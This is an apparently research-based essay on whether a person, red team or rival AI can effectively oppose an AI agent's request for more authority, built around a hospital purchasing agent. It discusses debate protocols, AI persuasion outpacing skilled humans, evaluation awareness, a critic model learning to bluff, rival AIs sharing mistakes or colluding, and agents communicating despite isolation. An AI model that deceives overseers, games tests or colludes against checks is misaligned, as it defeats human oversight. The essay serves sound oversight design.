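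The *prover* divides its main claim into smaller ones. The *estimator* gives each of these a probability of being true. The prover then picks one and says whether the estimate is too high, too low or about right. They repeat the process on that claim until the last round, when a human judges a small claim directly. The prover gains points if it is right about the direction of the estimator's error and loses points if it is wrong.

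Suppose one of ten claims is false and neither side knows which. The estimator gives each a 10 percent chance of being false. The prover has to pick one and will probably pick a true claim. The estimate for that claim is wrong by only ten percentage points. If the prover hides the mistake again among ten smaller claims, the estimate will be off by about one point. The prover therefore gains very little by hiding a mistake. Under the older rules, the opponent had to find the false claim, but here the estimator wins if neither side can find it.

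At the hospital, the purchasing agent would be the prover and the counter-advocate would be the estimator. An experienced manager who can't find the faulty forecast may still know that forecasts for new suppliers are often wrong, and that knowledge would count. The bias towards refusal also suits an organisation that fears a wrongly granted request more than a wrongly refused one.

An honest prover can beat any estimator, but only with a *stable* argument, one whose conclusion does not depend heavily on any few of its claims. If each smaller claim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion must have at most a probability ρ × ε of changing, where a smaller ρ means a more stable argument. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that two-thirds of studies find effective. Errors would have to overturn a quarter of the favourable studies to remove the majority, so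 ρ = 4. An argument with 100 steps that all have to be right has ρ = 100. The protocol can't distinguish true unstable arguments from false ones, so it rejects both, and an agent with a correct but unstable argument would lose.

The protocol also requires the honest prover to know the answer to every smaller claim. The main obstacle for a weaker counter-advocate, however, is how much computation the estimator must do. With q claims in each round, the estimator's work grows with q × 2^(3q), where 2^(3q) is 64 for two claims and about a billion for ten. The estimator may also consult the prover's strategy at each step, so it needs somewhat more computing power than the prover even when q is small. Prover-estimator debate can spare an equally capable opponent a hopeless search, but it does not show that a weaker one can win.

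The proof shows that a suitable estimator exists, but its construction uses the correct answers, so in practice training would have to find the estimator. The guarantee also applies on average, so a hospital deciding on one $500,000 limit could still get the wrong verdict. Brown-Cohen and colleagues corrected an error in the original main theorem by redefining stability.

Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) strengthen the guarantees with a new protocol in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*. Its correctness holds in the worst case instead of on average, and honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does. They also prove that, within their model, the protocol is the best possible for each individual problem. The results still draw on the idea of stable arguments.

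### Does a request for authority meet the conditions?

All of these results hold only if the opponent has access to the relevant material, including the order log, the agent's messages to suppliers and the results of any trials. The hospital group also has to prevent the agent from editing those records, because the disclosure models assume that evidence can't be forged and the agent creates many of the entries.

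The two sides must also want opposite outcomes. In the models, the opponent gains from refusal, but a policy can require a counter-advocate to argue for refusal even if they gain nothing from it. For example, a purchasing manager who would be glad to sign fewer orders may argue for refusal as instructed but not search the log very hard.

The dispute then has to end in a question that the approver can answer correctly. That is hard for $500,000 orders, because only eight drafts in the log were above $100,000. The other 232 were for $100,000 or less, so the two sides would have far more evidence to argue from if the request were for a $100,000 limit. The theorems therefore fit small extensions of authority better than large ones.

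A case for more authority can be stable if it rests on many separate records, because a few errors won't change the conclusion. A case that rests on a chain of forecasts about prices, demand and new suppliers is much less likely to be stable. The agent chooses which kind of case to make, unless the approver insists on one.

How capable the opponent must be depends on the kind of argument. To disclose a damaging page from the log, it only has to find the page. To contest a fully written argument, it must be able to work through the steps. To win a prover-estimator debate, it needs at least as much computing power as the requester.

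The approver must also judge each fact or step on its merits, regardless of who presents it or how well. In the theorems, a dishonest debater can use unlimited computation to choose its words, but those words can't change how the judge answers the final question. None of the theorems would cover a requester that could make a director read 1/8 as 1/2 just by wording its reply well.

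## What happens to listeners when one side argues better than the other?

Listeners usually move further towards the side that argues better, but the quality of the argument and the listeners' existing opinions can matter more than the speaker's skill. A clumsy opponent with a sound objection may therefore partly offset a more skilled speaker's influence. An opponent with only poor objections may leave listeners more favourable to the request than if nobody had opposed it.

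The evidence comes from studies of British policy questions, moral dilemmas, criminal cases and beliefs about health. None of it concerns requests to give an AI more authority, and the largest study measured how persuasive each speaker was without an opponent.

### How far AI leads skilled people

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI systems with several kinds of human persuader in four experiments, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 listeners. In three of the experiments, listeners rated their agreement with one of ten British policy positions on a scale from 0 to 100. They then chatted by text, usually for about 15 minutes, with an AI or a person who argued for that position, and rated their agreement again. Most listeners did this more than once. Nobody told them which kind of partner they had. A comparison group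 chatted with an AI about something other than politics.

The strongest human group was 56 competitive debaters. All had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They voted on which positions they could argue best, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

| Human persuaders | Points they moved listeners, compared with a neutral chat | AI's lead in points |
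|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

Coaching made little difference. Forty-three of the debaters came back for two four-hour sessions in which they practised against the AI, saw how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the listener, and read what the AI would have written in their place. The 4.6 in the table pools three experiments. Compared only with the AI in the same experiment, the debaters trailed by 6.0 points before coaching and 4.1 after. They themselves improved by 1.0 point, which could easily be chance. If debaters this good gain so little from practising against the system that beat them, a purchasing manager is unlikely to catch up with the hospital's agent by taking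 a course.

When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it lost its lead and tied the coached debaters, with a difference of 0.0 points (95 percent confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6). It normally replied in less than a second with 294 words on average, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. The limits also reduced the number of checkable claims it made per conversation from about 37 to about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89 percent of the variation in how far they moved listeners. This is strong circumstantial evidence that the AI led because it made more claims, but it isn't proof, because nobody varied the number of claims separately from length and speed.

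The claims didn't have to be true to persuade. The number of accurate claims alone was a weaker predictor of persuasion (75 percent of the variation). Listeners also hardly noticed false claims, whose share of a speaker's total had a correlation of only 0.05 with listeners' sense that the speaker had lied or made things up. The purchasing agent could honestly get much the same benefit by sending the finance director 37 true and favourable facts. An opponent who needs a minute and a half to answer each fact won't get through the list, which is the main argument for limiting the length of both cases.

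Scepticism gave listeners little protection. Of those who began by opposing the position, 48 percent supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent for the groups of human persuaders. Knowledge helped slightly, as the AI led by 7.0 points among listeners who knew fairly little about the issue and by 5.4 among those who knew quite a lot. A finance director who knows purchasing well would still be open to persuasion.

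The AI also persuaded people to give more money to charity. In the fourth experiment, the AI and canvassers from a British fundraising firm asked people to give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI raised the average gift by 21.3 pence and the canvassers raised it by 6.6 pence.

Most of the change in attitudes wore off. When 2,782 listeners answered again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4. This would do little to protect an organisation whose approver decides the same afternoon, because the agent would keep its $500,000 limit after the director's enthusiasm had faded.

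### From separate speeches to a contest

Each conversation in these experiments had only one persuader, so nobody heard an AI and a debater argue against each other. The 4.6 points measure the difference between separate conversations with one or the other.

Suppose the AI argues for a request, an elite debater argues against it, and their effects simply add up. The AI would move the listener 12.9 points towards approval and the debater would move the listener 8.3 points back, leaving a net shift of 4.6 points towards approval. On this rough calculation, the debater is less persuasive than the AI but still cancels nearly two-thirds of its effect. Even one of the ordinary online workers, at 4.7 points, would cancel more than a third.

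The real figures could be lower or higher. The debaters picked the positions they found easiest to argue, whereas a counter-advocate has to oppose whatever the agent requests, and the agent can rebut its arguments. But Hackenburg and colleagues disabled copying and pasting and made the human persuaders write every message during the conversation. A counter-advocate at the hospital could spend weeks on a written case and attach pages from the order log, while the persuaders in the experiments could only make claims.

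The bigger uncertainty is whether two speakers' effects on a listener add up at all when the speakers respond to each other. A strong speaker might rebut a weak one so thoroughly that the objections have no effect, or the weak speaker might supply the one fact that makes the listener distrust everything else.

### Debates between unequal AIs

In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) had models of unequal ability debate one another. The debaters were OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. The judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, was less capable than any of them. The models debated 145 questions with no agreed answer, such as whether a scientist should keep working on a project after realising that the military would probably use it for mass destruction.

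The strongest debater, o3, won more than 70 percent of its debates. Carro and colleagues gave the models Elo ratings. When the debaters took turns, o3 scored 108, Claude Sonnet 4 scored 6, Gemini scored −54 and GPT-4o scored −60. The ratings imply that GPT-4o would win about 28 percent of its debates against o3.

Yet in most debates, the side mattered more than the debater. For any given question, the judge chose the same side about 85 percent of the time, whoever argued for it. This is compatible with skill affecting win rates because, when both debaters spoke simultaneously, every model argued both sides of every question. A model that never changed the judge's choice would win exactly half its debates, because it would be on the favoured side half the time. A model that won every debate on the favoured side and 40 percent of those on the other side would win 70 percent overall.

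Carro and colleagues think the judge's prior beliefs played a large part in this consistency. One side may also have often had the better case. For example, one question was whether a judge should take a bribe to let a defendant go, and taking the bribe is hard to defend. If the better case wins even when a weaker model argues it, the disadvantage of the hospital's counter-advocate matters less. But if the judge had mostly decided beforehand, a finance director who already likes the agent will approve the request however good the objections are. We can't tell these explanations apart using questions that have no right answers.

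The models were also more persuasive when they argued for what they apparently believed. Carro and colleagues first asked each model every question several times, in different words, and kept only the questions that all four models answered consistently. Each model's rating was higher when it argued for the side it had chosen than when it argued for the other. If this holds generally, a rival AI that privately agrees with a request will oppose it less effectively, which would be useful as long as the rival tends to be right.

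The side a model believed in may have won more often simply because the judge agreed with it. Language models have similar training and often give similar answers to moral questions, so this could happen even if the model argued equally well for both sides. A separate comparison gives another reason to doubt that models argued better for the side they believed in. When GPT-5 compared single arguments by the same model without being told which side the model believed, it rated the arguments against the model's own beliefs as clearer and more relevant.

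In some of the debates, a model could pick its side after reading a description of a judge who probably disagreed with its beliefs, and it often switched to the side the judge would like. A requester such as the purchasing agent can similarly stress savings to a finance director and reliability to a head nurse. It can also ask for whatever it expects to get, while the counter-advocate has to argue for refusal whichever of them is deciding.

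When the debaters took turns, the second speaker won far more often than expected by chance in five of the six pairings. The second speaker could respond to the first speaker's latest argument and had the last word. An agent that always replies last would therefore have an advantage beyond its skill.

### The same kind of case with a different lawyer

A model judging moral dilemmas is very different from an official making a decision with consequences. Criminal courts are more similar, because both sides have representatives and the result matters. It is usually hard to tell whether a lawyer does well because of skill or easy cases. It is easier in some public defenders' offices, which represent people too poor to hire a lawyer, because they have assigned cases more or less at random.

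*The Luck of the Draw* (Abrams and Yoon, 2007) examines a public defender's office in Las Vegas whose 76 lawyers handled 11,866 felony cases that began between 2003 and 2005. Managers assigned lawyers to hearing dates months ahead, before anybody knew which defendants would appear. Of all defendants, 39 percent served time. The rate was 14 percentage points lower for defendants with a lawyer at the 90th percentile of ability than for those with a lawyer at the 10th. The better lawyers also reduced the expected sentence, which averaged seven months, by 1.2 months.

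Some of the 14 points may be luck. The lawyers had only about 156 cases each, so even if they were equally able, their clients' incarceration rates would differ by about ten points between the 10th and 90th percentiles. The effect of experience is better evidence that skill matters. Clients of lawyers with ten years in the office served 17 percent less time on average than clients of lawyers in their first year. Attending a highly ranked law school made no measurable difference. A follow-up, *Understanding High Skill Worker Productivity Using Random Case Assignment* (Abrams and Yoon, 2008), found that knowing which lawyer had the case doubled the share of the variation in sentence length that could be explained.

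Two other comparisons suggest that the lawyer's working arrangements matter too. In Philadelphia, one in five murder defendants too poor to hire a lawyer is randomly assigned to the public defenders' office, and the rest get private lawyers appointed by the court. *How Much Difference Does the Lawyer Make?* (Anderson and Heaton, 2012) reports that the public defenders' clients had a 19 percent lower conviction rate and were 62 percent less likely to receive a life sentence. *Make or Buy?* (Shem-Tov) compared San Francisco co-defendants who had different kinds of lawyer. Public defenders reduced the probability of a prison sentence by 22 percent and the length of sentences by 10 percent.

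Anderson and Heaton blame the appointed lawyers' worse results partly on low pay and relative isolation. Their explanation is encouraging for a weaker counter-advocate, because an organisation can provide time, money and colleagues more easily than talent. It also fits Alexander George's advice to make up the difference for advocates who have fewer resources.

These results reflect more than how well lawyers argue in front of a judge. Roughly nine in ten American criminal cases end in a guilty plea, so much of a defender's work is reading the file, finding the weak points and bargaining with a prosecutor. A counter-advocate at the hospital would do much of this too, for example by getting the agent to accept a $50,000 limit. But the studies compare better lawyers with worse ones, and every defendant in them had a lawyer. They suggest that a weak counter-advocate would do worse than a strong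 one, but they don't show whether a weak one is better than none.

### Poor speakers and poor arguments

An opponent can be weak because it presents good objections badly or because it has none. Political scientists have studied the second problem by giving people strong and weak arguments about the same policy.

Chong and Druckman (2007), in *Framing Public Opinion in Competitive Democracies*, asked people about a plan to limit urban growth. They used *frames*, which are ways of presenting an issue so that one consideration seems to decide it. They knew from earlier tests that people found some frames much more convincing than others. Preserving open space was a strong argument for the plan, and the plan's economic cost was a strong argument against it. The claim that voters didn't know enough to decide such matters was a weak argument against it. Participants saw one frame, or several from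 one or both sides, and some saw the same frame more than once.

Strong frames changed opinions, and weak ones mostly did not. When a strong frame competed with a weak one on the other side, opinions moved toward the strong one, even if the weak one appeared more often. Two strong frames on opposite sides largely cancelled each other out. Competition therefore protected people from one-sided persuasion only when both sides had a strong frame.

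At the hospital, "managers changed five of the eight largest drafts" is probably a strong argument, and mentioning it once could persuade listeners more than repeating the 96 percent acceptance rate several times. This doesn't contradict the finding that an AI persuades by volume, because the AI made 37 different claims, while Chong and Druckman repeated the same few considerations. A requester with many separate points in its favour may still benefit from making all of them.

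Chong and Druckman also saw signs that a weak frame, presented beside a strong opposing one, could push some people further towards the strong side. If an approver reacts that way to an opponent's weak argument, the organisation would have been better off without the opponent.

### How a poor objection can raise approval

McKenzie, Lee and Chen found the same effect more directly in *When Negative Evidence Increases Confidence* (2002). People read one side of an invented dispute, said how confident they were that it was right, and then read the other side. A strong reply lowered their confidence in the first side, but a weak reply could raise it, even though every point in the reply favoured the other side. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that listeners expect a case to reach some minimum strength and count a weaker one against the side making it.

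A listener can reasonably be reassured when somebody whose job is to find problems finds only a trivial one, because there may be nothing worse to find. How reassured the listener should be depends on how good that person is at finding problems.

Suppose again that the finance director starts at odds of 4 to 1 that the expansion is safe and needs 9 to 1 to approve it. The counter-advocate searches the order log and complains only about spelling mistakes in the agent's notes. A thorough investigator would find something serious 90 percent of the time if the expansion was unsafe and 30 percent of the time if it was safe. For a careless investigator, the figures would be 40 and 20 percent respectively.

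| Who searched the log | Chance of finding nothing serious, if safe | The same chance, if unsafe | Odds of safety afterwards | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | – | – | 4 to 1 (80 percent) | Refuse |
| A thorough investigator | 70 percent | 10 percent | 28 to 1 (97 percent) | Approve |
| A careless investigator | 80 percent | 60 percent | 5.3 to 1 (84 percent) | Refuse |

The director mistakes a careless investigator for a thorough one, so she approves a request that she should refuse and would have refused if there had been no opponent. An impressive title, a large budget or a long report would make this mistake more likely. So would calling the counter-advocate's memo "the strongest case against the request" when it is only the strongest case that this counter-advocate could find.

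Tormala and Petty (2002), in *What Doesn't Kill Me Makes Me Stronger*, found that the apparent strength of an argument affects people's certainty too. Students read and argued against the same message for compulsory final-year exams, but the researchers told some that its arguments were strong and others that they were weak. Students who believed they had resisted strong arguments became more certain of their original opinion, while those who believed they had resisted weak ones did not.

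An objection the director recognises as feeble may therefore do little harm to her judgment. The risk is greater when a feeble objection carries the authority of an official opponent. *Resisting Persuasion by the Skin of One's Teeth* (Tormala, Clarkson and Petty, 2006) reports later experiments in which people who felt they had resisted a message badly became less certain of their opinions, even though the opinions they stated hadn't changed. So a director who overrules an objection but can't say why may approve the request and then watch the agent more closely.

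The effects Tormala and Petty found depended on how good people thought the arguments were, while the bolstering Nemeth found with devil's advocates depended on the opponent's role. An assigned opponent who raises poor objections could cause both problems.

A thoughtful approver may be better at telling good objections from bad ones, but the evidence is mixed. Cacioppo, Petty and Morris reported in 1983 that argument quality made more difference to people who enjoy thinking hard. In 2016, the large Many Labs 3 project failed to replicate the finding. Luttrell, Petty and Xu (2017) blamed the project's version of the experiment and found the effect with a revised one. Ebersole and colleagues then repeated their work with 1,219 people in nine places. They found the effect with the revised version but could not confirm that this version worked better than the one that had failed. The effect is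 probably real and fairly small, so choosing a reflective finance director would not do much to protect the hospital from a badly prepared opponent.

### When the requester answers the objections

The agent will usually get a chance to respond, and if it answers a weak objection well, listeners may be less persuaded by a better objection later. William McGuire proposed this effect in the early 1960s by analogy with vaccination. In his *inoculation theory*, people who have heard a weakened attack on a belief, together with a reply to it, are more resistant to a full attack later.

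McGuire and Papageorgis (1961) tested the idea on health beliefs that almost nobody questions, such as that people should brush their teeth after every meal. Students rated their agreement on a 15-point scale. Agreement averaged 12.6 without any attack and 6.6 after an essay attacking the beliefs. Students who had previously worked through arguments in favour of the beliefs were hardly better protected, scoring 7.4 after the attack. Those who had worked through some objections and replies to them scored 10.3.

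Later research found a more modest effect. *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Inoculation Theory* (Banas and Rains, 2010) combined 54 tests and found that inoculated people resisted an attack better than unprepared people by 0.43 standard deviations, which would put the average inoculated person ahead of about two-thirds of the unprepared. Inoculation worked equally well whether the attack used objections people had already heard or new ones. Contrary to the theory, resistance did not increase with how threatened people felt or how much they cared about the issue, and it began to fade after about two weeks.

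The finding about new objections should worry a counter-advocate most. If the counter-advocate opens with the spelling mistakes and the agent answers politely, the director may be harder to persuade when the late deliveries come up, even though the two are unrelated. But inoculation protects a belief that people already hold, so a director who hasn't yet formed a view has little to protect, while one who leans towards approval has more. Because the protection fades, a weak objection to this year's request would probably do little to protect next year's.

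A requester can raise objections to its own request and answer them without an opponent. *How to Handle Opposing Arguments in Persuasive Messages* (O'Keefe, 1999) combined 107 studies, with about 20,000 participants in total, that compared one-sided messages with messages that also mentioned the other side. Messages that raised objections and refuted them were slightly more persuasive than one-sided ones. The correlation was about 0.08, which is roughly the difference between persuading 54 people in every hundred and persuading 46. Messages that mentioned objections without refuting them were slightly less persuasive than one-sided ones, with a correlation of about −0.05.

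Both effects are small, but they point in opposite directions, so the result depends largely on whether an objection gets a convincing answer. In O'Keefe's studies, the persuader chose which objections to mention, and nobody challenged the replies. The purchasing agent could do the same by admitting that two new suppliers delivered late and blaming a port strike. A counter-advocate could check whether the strike affected both suppliers and bring up the eight largest drafts, which the agent would have no reason to mention. But the director may feel she has already heard the other side from the agent and see no need for a separate opponent.

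## Who should hold the role: a person, a red team or a rival AI?

A red team is usually the strongest opponent when it can demonstrate a failure, because a repeatable failure needs little explanation. A rival AI can search a long record faster than the other two, but it may make the same mistakes as the requester. A person is slower and reads less of the record, but knows things that nobody wrote down. Nobody seems to have compared all three on the same request, so the table is based on judgment about the hospital group, not on measurements.

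| | Purchasing manager | Red team | Rival AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the system | Knows the suppliers and the staff, but can't read the whole log | Learns how the agent fails by testing it | Can read the whole log, but little beyond it |
| Speed | Days | Weeks | Minutes |
| Credibility with the finance director | A colleague she can question, though one playing a part | High for failures that others can repeat | Uncertain, since some people ignore an AI's objections |
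| Cost | A few days' salary | The highest of the three | Low for each request after the first |
| Independence from the requester | Weak if the manager's boss championed the agent | Depends on who pays the team | Weak if both AIs make the same mistakes |

### Two advocates or one neutral investigator

The hospital group could do without an opponent and pay one neutral person to investigate both sides. Dewatripont and Tirole (1999), in *Advocates*, give an economic reason why two partisans may find more evidence. In their basic model, the decision-maker can't see how hard anyone has searched and can pay people only according to her final decision. She chooses between two opposite changes and the status quo. She should make a change if she has evidence for that change alone, and keep the status quo if she has evidence for both or neither.

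Suppose the finance director can raise the purchasing agent's limit, lower it or leave it unchanged. A search for reasons to raise it costs $3,000 in labor and has a 40 percent chance of success. A search for reasons to lower it has the same cost and odds. The director hires one investigator to do both searches. If she offered a bonus for leaving the limit unchanged, the investigator would earn it by doing nothing, so the bonus has to depend on a change.

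After one search, the chance of a change is 40 percent. After two, it is only 48 percent, because the findings cancel out if both searches succeed. The second search costs the investigator $3,000 and raises the chance of a bonus by eight percentage points, so it is worthwhile only if the bonus is at least $37,500. With that bonus, the director would pay an average of $18,000 for two searches that cost $6,000. If each search succeeded half the time or more, no bonus would make the second one worthwhile.

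Now suppose she hires two advocates, one who earns a bonus only if the limit goes up and one who earns it only if the limit goes down. Each has a 24 percent chance of winning, because its own search must succeed and the other's must fail. A bonus of $12,500 is enough to cover each advocate's search costs on average, so the director pays an average of $6,000 for both searches. A neutral investigator who found evidence on both sides could collect the bonus by hiding the evidence for one side, but neither advocate can hide what the other has found.

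The hospital's counter-advocate defends the existing limit instead of arguing for a lower one, but the same reasoning applies. The agent has already submitted the facts in its favour, so an opponent who earns a bonus for refusal probably won't get the bonus if they find no evidence against the request.

The result depends on paying people by outcome, which few hospitals would do. A salaried neutral investigator with some professional pride might do both searches anyway, and late deliveries might later expose one who was careless. *Advocates* is still a warning about giving the role to a purchasing manager who earns the same however hard she looks. *Partisan Advocates*, a later extension of the model, also allows payment for the information itself and finds that partisan agents still cost less to hire than impartial ones.

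The argument is weaker for a rival AI. A model doesn't need a bonus to run a second search, and the hospital can check the computer records to see whether it ran one. But rewards do shape a model during training. Kenton and colleagues rewarded a critic only for votes against a solution, and it learned to bluff.

### A repeatable failure needs little eloquence

A red team can produce new evidence, while a manager or a rival AI with access only to the log is limited to the evidence in it. Suppose the team copies the purchasing system and sends the agent ten quotes from suppliers that don't exist, and the agent accepts seven. The team can give the finance director the quotes and let her staff repeat the test. Even if the agent writes far better than anyone on the team, its writing won't affect the result.

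The agent can still dispute what the result means, for example by claiming that the real system would have blocked an unregistered supplier. The team can respond by repeating the test with a registered one, which is often easier than winning the argument and suits an opponent who is a capable tester but a poor speaker.

A small team can do this work at a large organisation. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, two researchers found faults in OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents during a three-week visit in 2026. One came from METR and the other from Redwood Research, both nonprofits that study AI safety. OpenAI says it has since patched the faults that affected its production safeguards, but neither nonprofit has verified this. OpenAI gave the researchers access to its code, documents and some of its technical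 staff, which an ordinary critic would not have had.

A test that finds nothing is much weaker evidence, because a model may recognise that it is being tested (*evaluation awareness*) and behave better than it otherwise would. In a review of Anthropic's safety case for Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) gave this as a reason to doubt how much the company's tests for misbehaviour could detect. The red team would have the same problem if the fake quotes were obviously fake. Tests also can't determine how much risk the hospitals should accept, so somebody still has to argue about that.

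### Reviewers who are free to agree

AI companies already let outsiders examine one kind of one-sided case. Anthropic publishes risk reports arguing that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Much like the purchasing agent, the company has the most information and chooses what to include, though the reports are about risk, not a model's request for authority.

Anthropic released its pilot report in 2025 with two reviews, one by its own Alignment Stress-Testing Team and one by METR. The report's main writers largely agreed with the reviews but did not endorse every concern. METR (2025) had read the unredacted report and a draft of the internal review, and had interviewed key employees. For a later report, on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic asked everyone reviewing the redacted passages to comment on whether the redactions were justified. A counter-advocate with the full order log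 could likewise comment on whether the agent was right to leave out the facts it did.

None of these reviewers has the job of opposing the report. In March 2026, METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of Claude Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe was "very low but not negligible", but called several of the supporting claims weak. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR concluded that the evidence in another report did not adequately support Anthropic's conclusion. One problem was that a survey of how people used the model provided little information about the overall risk. In November, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk had been low in July, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

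METR's agreement is informative because METR could have disagreed. But a neutral reviewer who is broadly satisfied has less reason to keep looking than someone whose job is to find the case against the request. For a large request, the hospital group might want both a neutral reviewer and an assigned opponent, and it should not present one as the other.

The reviews also show how hard it is to be independent of the organisation under review. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the report, and Anthropic could veto or redact what they wrote, though it made no redactions. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic announced that a METR team would get access similar to an employee's, and said that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate.

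Another of Anthropic's evaluators is the consulting firm Accenture, which runs a joint business group with Anthropic. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that a group of evaluators objected to such arrangements in an open letter, and that the AI companies still largely control what outsiders can see. The hospital would have a similar problem if it hired its red team from the firm that sold it the purchasing agent.

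### Rival AIs and shared mistakes

A rival AI can't object to a mistake that it also makes. Suppose the order log marks an order as "delivered" when it leaves the supplier's warehouse. If the requester thinks this means the order has reached the hospital, it will overstate how punctual the suppliers are. A rival that reads the log the same way won't notice the error, but a purchasing manager who has waited for the lorries would.

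Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how similar models' mistakes are. Counting how often two models agree is misleading, because accurate models agree whenever both are right. If two models are each right 90 percent of the time and their errors are unrelated, both will be right on 81 percent of questions and both wrong on 1 percent, for a total of 82 percent. A standard measure corrects for this:

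k = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

Here c_obs is the share of questions on which both models are right or both are wrong, and c_exp is the share expected if their errors were unrelated. If the two models in the example matched on 91 percent of questions, k would be 0.5, halfway between unrelated and identical. Goel and colleagues refined the measure by counting two different wrong answers as a disagreement and by using the probability each model gave to each answer.

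In tests of 130 models, more capable models made more similar mistakes, even when different companies had developed them. If the hospital group replaces a weak rival with a stronger one, the new rival may therefore make more of the same mistakes as the requester. The tests were multiple-choice, however, and didn't establish why the similarity increased. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a similar pattern. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 42 percent of the time on one collection of tests and 60 percent on another, roughly double the rate expected by chance.

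Similarity matters even more if an AI screens the requests. Goel and colleagues had nine models mark other models' written answers without an answer key. All nine gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after adjustment for accuracy. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, accepted 71 percent of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct, but only 67 percent of those from a Llama model that had done better on the multiple-choice version of the test. If the finance director used an AI screener, it would be safer to build the requester, the rival and the screener on three different models.

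Choosing models from different companies may not help much with predictions. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, a Claude model and a Gemini model on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors, against a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for people. Some of that correlation probably comes from surprising events, which make every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction, rather than from shared blind spots. But the result is still a reason not to treat three models' agreement about next year's deliveries as three separate opinions.

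### How much do three opponents add?

Using several opponents helps only if they miss different flaws. Suppose each of three opponents has a 40 percent chance of finding a given flaw. If those chances are independent, at least one opponent finds it 78 percent of the time, since all three miss it 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 21.6 percent of the time. If all three always miss the same flaws, the chance of finding it stays at 40 percent, the same as with one opponent.

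Most real cases will fall in between. Suppose half of all flaws are easy and half are hard. Each opponent finds an easy flaw 70 percent of the time and a hard one 10 percent of the time, which is still 40 percent overall. Three opponents together find 97 percent of the easy flaws but only 27 percent of the hard ones.

| Three opponents, each finding 40 percent of flaws | Flaws that at least one finds |
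|---|---|
| Independent chances | 78 percent |
| The same flaws are hard for all three | 62 percent |
| All blind spots shared | 40 percent |

Two opponents with independent chances would find 64 percent. Adding one purchasing manager with different blind spots would therefore help more than adding another two copies of the same rival AI.

The opponents shouldn't vote on which objections to raise. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) put legal questions to 15 models and found that their majority answer was right 84.3 percent of the time, compared with 90.5 percent for the best single model. On 98.4 percent of the questions, at least one model was right. A vote would discard many of those correct minority answers. A finance director who can check each objection against the order log could benefit from an objection that only one opponent raised.

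She would also have to deal with more false alarms. If each opponent raises a serious but mistaken objection to 20 percent of sound requests, three independent opponents will raise at least one against 49 percent of them.

### Could the requester and its rival collude?

Besides making the same mistakes by accident, two AIs could cooperate on purpose. The rival might notice the late deliveries but complain only about spelling, perhaps because it also favours giving AI systems more authority, or because it expects the same leniency when it makes its own request.

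Drexler (2019) argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* that people can readily prevent collusion among AI systems that answer questions, even very capable ones. A joint deception works only if every system able to expose it stays silent. He therefore proposed making cooperation fragile, for example by using many systems with different abilities and roles and giving them little chance to communicate or build a shared history. He returned to the argument in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* and asked what would make collusion a losing strategy even for an entirely self-interested AI.

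Using more AI systems helps only if they differ. If each of 20 systems independently had a 90 percent chance of joining a deception, all 20 would join only 12 percent of the time. If they were copies that always made the same choice, all 20 would join 90 percent of the time.

Critics object that very capable systems might coordinate without exchanging messages, by predicting what the others will do. They also argue that current training methods may not produce a set of AIs that refuse to collude, even if one is possible in principle. Some who find Drexler persuasive about large, carefully designed groups still expect two unconstrained players, as in debate, to become more likely to collude as they become more capable. One requester facing one rival AI is much closer to the two-player case than to Drexler's, particularly if the same two meet over every request.

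Keeping the systems apart is difficult too. Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* reports that agents communicated with one another during an evaluation in July 2026, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them.

None of this shows that a purchasing agent and its rival would collude over a spending limit. Shared mistakes seem more likely today, because researchers have repeatedly measured them in ordinary models. Some precautions help with both problems, such as choosing a rival from a different developer and having a person search part of the log separately. Erasing the rival's memory between requests would make it harder for the two to trade favours, but it would also remove the rival's record of what the agent promised last time.

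### AI devil's advocates in human groups

A rival AI also has to get people to take its objections seriously. In an early experiment, described in *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate* (Chiang, Lu and colleagues, 2024), 120 small groups predicted whether criminal defendants would reoffend within two years. Each group saw an AI model's prediction before discussing the case. In most groups, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 joined as a devil's advocate and argued against either that prediction or the majority's first opinion. It spoke only at the start in some groups and responded throughout in others.

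Only one of the four versions made groups significantly more accurate than having no devil's advocate. It opposed the AI's prediction and kept responding, which makes it the closest of the four to a counter-advocate. The result is fragile (p = 0.047), because with four versions there was up to a 19 percent chance that at least one would pass the usual threshold by luck. No version significantly reduced how often groups followed the AI when it was wrong, which is what the hospital group would most want from an opponent.

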